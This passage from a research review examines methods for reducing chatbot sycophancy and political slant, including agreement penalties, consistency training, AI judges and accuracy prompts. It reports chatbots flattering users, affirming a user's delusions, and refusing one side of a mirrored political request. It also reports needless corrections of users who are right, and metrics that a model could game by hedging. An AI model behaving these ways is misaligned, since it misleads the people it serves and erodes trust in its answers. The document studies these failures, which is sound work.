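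The rule is no better when both parties dislike the truth. If 30% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans would approve an answer giving most economists' view of rent control, and 65% of each would approve an answer that contradicts it, the false answer would win. The Community Notes formula would also give the false answer the higher quality score, because the parties rate it alike and the viewpoint term would not account for any of its approval. Keeping a record of how raters disagreed helped when Ali and colleagues trained models on toxicity ratings, but it would not help here, because the disagreement is within each party rather than between them.

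In practice, raters might approve an unwelcome answer that cites good evidence, and Community Notes asks them whether a note is helpful, not whether they like its conclusion. Requiring agreement across parties would then give more accurate results than in these examples. But the improvement would come from raters' willingness to follow evidence, which the requirement can't create.

### Penalizing agreement

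A penalty on agreement changes the reward directly. Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy this way in 2024 by looking for signs of it in the reward model's internal activity and lowering the score accordingly. Shapira and colleagues later derived a minimal penalty that applies only when the user's belief is false. A real detector may detect agreement much more easily than falsehood, in which case it will penalize agreement with users who are right.

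In the worked example with 70% believers, penalizing agreement helps a user who wrongly says that crime rose but harms one who correctly says that it fell. Without a penalty, the chatbot gives each of them the correct answer only 27% of the time. If the developer subtracts the minimal penalty, 0.36, from every answer that agrees with the user, the mistaken user gets the correct answer 70% of the time. The other user gets it only 6% of the time, because it loses points both for being unpopular with raters and for agreeing with the user. A test that used only mistaken users would show only the large improvement.

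Users are often right when they object. SycEval, a 2025 test by Fanous and colleagues, had simulated users challenge chatbots' answers to mathematical and medical questions. According to *PARROT* (2025), the test separates "progressive" changes, from a wrong answer to a right one, from "regressive" changes in the other direction. The United Nations University (UNU) reports that 43.5% of responses were progressive and 14.7% regressive, so a penalty on every change of answer would have penalized about three improvements for each new error. The ratio depends on how many answers were wrong to begin with, because a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes has fewer to correct. The 58% "sycophancy" rate that UNU calls alarming combines both kinds of change, and most of it consists of chatbots accepting valid corrections.

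### Consistency training on mirrored prompts

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, trained a model to treat matching requests from the left and right the same way. In their test, a model argues for and against each topic in 50 political pairs, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan or socialism and capitalism. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to make "a blanket attack on Islam" and offered a more qualified critique instead.

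An AI judge compares the two replies for slanted rhetoric, using a list of 38 techniques such as selective caveats and unrepresentative examples. Another judge scores how helpful each reply is. Either score alone is easy to game, because a model can look balanced by hedging on everything or look helpful by enthusiastically arguing whatever it is asked to.

Phan and colleagues therefore trained on both. For the prompts about framing, an AI judge placed each reply on a scale between a left-leaning and a right-leaning reference answer, and replies at the midpoint earned the highest reward. They multiplied this reward by another for helpfulness, so even a neutral refusal earned nothing. Training on about 1,000 prompts raised the balance score of Qwen3-14B from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%. The best of the other models they tested, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4% for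 balance and 87.6% for helpfulness.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did the grading during training and GPT-5.5 did the final grading, so it is less likely that Qwen just learned one grader's preferences. Qwen also improved from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's test of even-handedness, which uses different prompts. But the "Helpfulness Consistency" score is weaker evidence of equal treatment than its name suggests, because it is an average over all replies. A model that fully helped one side and half-helped the other would score 75%, higher than a model that helped both sides equally at 70%.

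None of these scores measures factual accuracy, and rewarding answers midway between two reference answers could make replies less accurate. Suppose the left-leaning reference answer correctly stated that violent crime fell in 2024 and the right-leaning one that it rose. A detailed reply that gave both claims equal weight would be closest to the midpoint, and a judge might well find it helpful. *The Silicon Mirror* (2026) would class that reply as sycophantic if the user believed that crime rose, because its criteria include "false balance" and calling a clear factual answer "nuanced".

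Phan and colleagues intend their method only for the contested gap between left- and right-leaning framings, and expect it to leave consensus positions alone. Someone still has to decide which questions are contested, and the model may also start balancing its answers to questions that aren't. The reference answers can also introduce a slant. Gemini wrote them, and if its left-leaning answers were milder than its right-leaning ones, the midpoint between them would be off-centre. Phan and colleagues checked for this when choosing the model to write the references, but they have not tried references written by people.

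They suggest that the same method could reduce sycophancy, with one reference answer that always agrees with the user and another that always contradicts them. This would need care on factual questions, because the user may be right. If a user correctly says that crime fell, a reply halfway between the two references would be less accurate than the one that agrees.

### AI feedback from written principles

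The judges in consistency training are AI models applying written criteria. Anthropic introduced a general form of this approach in 2022 as Constitutional AI. A chatbot criticizes and revises its own drafts according to a list of principles, and an AI model then uses those principles, in place of human raters, to choose the less harmful of two answers. A developer can publish such principles and change them quickly, which is much harder to do with the habits of many raters.

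Whether AI feedback improves accuracy depends partly on the principles that guide it. In the experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, criteria that opposed values such as supportiveness barely reduced inappropriate agreement. Principles that directly required accuracy might reduce it more, but the experiment did not include any.

The benefit of replacing human raters with an AI judge also depends on the model's knowledge. Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the same kinds of debates as their human participants. It was right 69.8% of the time, against 70.1% for people, so replacing the people with that model would not have improved accuracy. When the researchers told GPT-4o to judge as a particular participant would, with that person's background and beliefs about COVID-19, its accuracy rose to 77–79%. This is surprising, since half of the participants were sceptics, and it is a reason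 to test AI judges on each subject before relying on them. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a newer one would probably have more knowledge.

### Changing the prompt

Prompting is the easiest remedy to apply and to undo because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares several prompts as baselines. One gently asks the model to consider whether a claim is correct before agreeing. A firmer one tells it to treat users' claims "as hypotheses to evaluate" and not to change an answer "merely because the user pushes back". Unlike a flat penalty on agreement, this wording leaves the model free to change its answer when the user offers a good reason.

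Instructions to put accuracy first can reduce sycophancy in current models. *FIGS* tested such a prompt on eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Under an ordinary prompt, their failure rates for sycophancy ranged from 26% for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The accuracy prompt lowered the rate for all eight.

It also made seven of the eight models fail more often at "calibrated validation", which roughly means giving users the support or credit that their situation warrants. A user who had reasoned well might get a needless correction. The researchers call this the "paternalism trap". A shorter accuracy prompt had the same effect on three of the four models tested, and a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still had it on two.

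Prompting models to be politically balanced can involve a similar trade-off. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude models Anthropic's published even-handedness instructions, the models' rhetoric became more balanced, but their replies became less helpful by about the same amount.

Another approach changes the user's message. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that chatbots were less sycophantic when it turned users' statements into questions, so that "I'm sure crime rose last year" might become "Did crime rise last year?" Sycophancy fell most when the rewriting took two steps. UK AISI attributes the effect to models inferring how committed users are to a position and agreeing more with the committed ones. Rewriting removes signs of commitment whether the user is right or wrong, so it should not push the model towards contradicting users who are right. But it can't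 correct errors that the model also makes on neutral questions, such as errors learned from raters' own beliefs.

The effect of an instruction may also wear off. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) interrupted conversations in which chatbots were affirming a simulated user's delusions and told the chatbots to be honest. They challenged the delusions, then went back to affirming them within a few turns. The same models criticized the claims correctly when shown them outside the conversation. Luthra suspects that a model's own earlier agreement outweighs a brief instruction, but has not tested this. Most of the experiments used one small model, Claude Haiku 5.5. Keeping the instruction in the system prompt might make its effect last longer.

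The researchers who simulated belief spirals also tried restricting the chatbot to true statements and, separately, warning users that it might flatter them. Both measures made false beliefs less common but did not eliminate them. A chatbot restricted to true statements could still answer a worried user with a list of the cities where violent crime had risen, without mentioning that the national rate had fallen. The Decoder reports that the researchers want developers to address sycophancy directly instead of relying on awareness campaigns.
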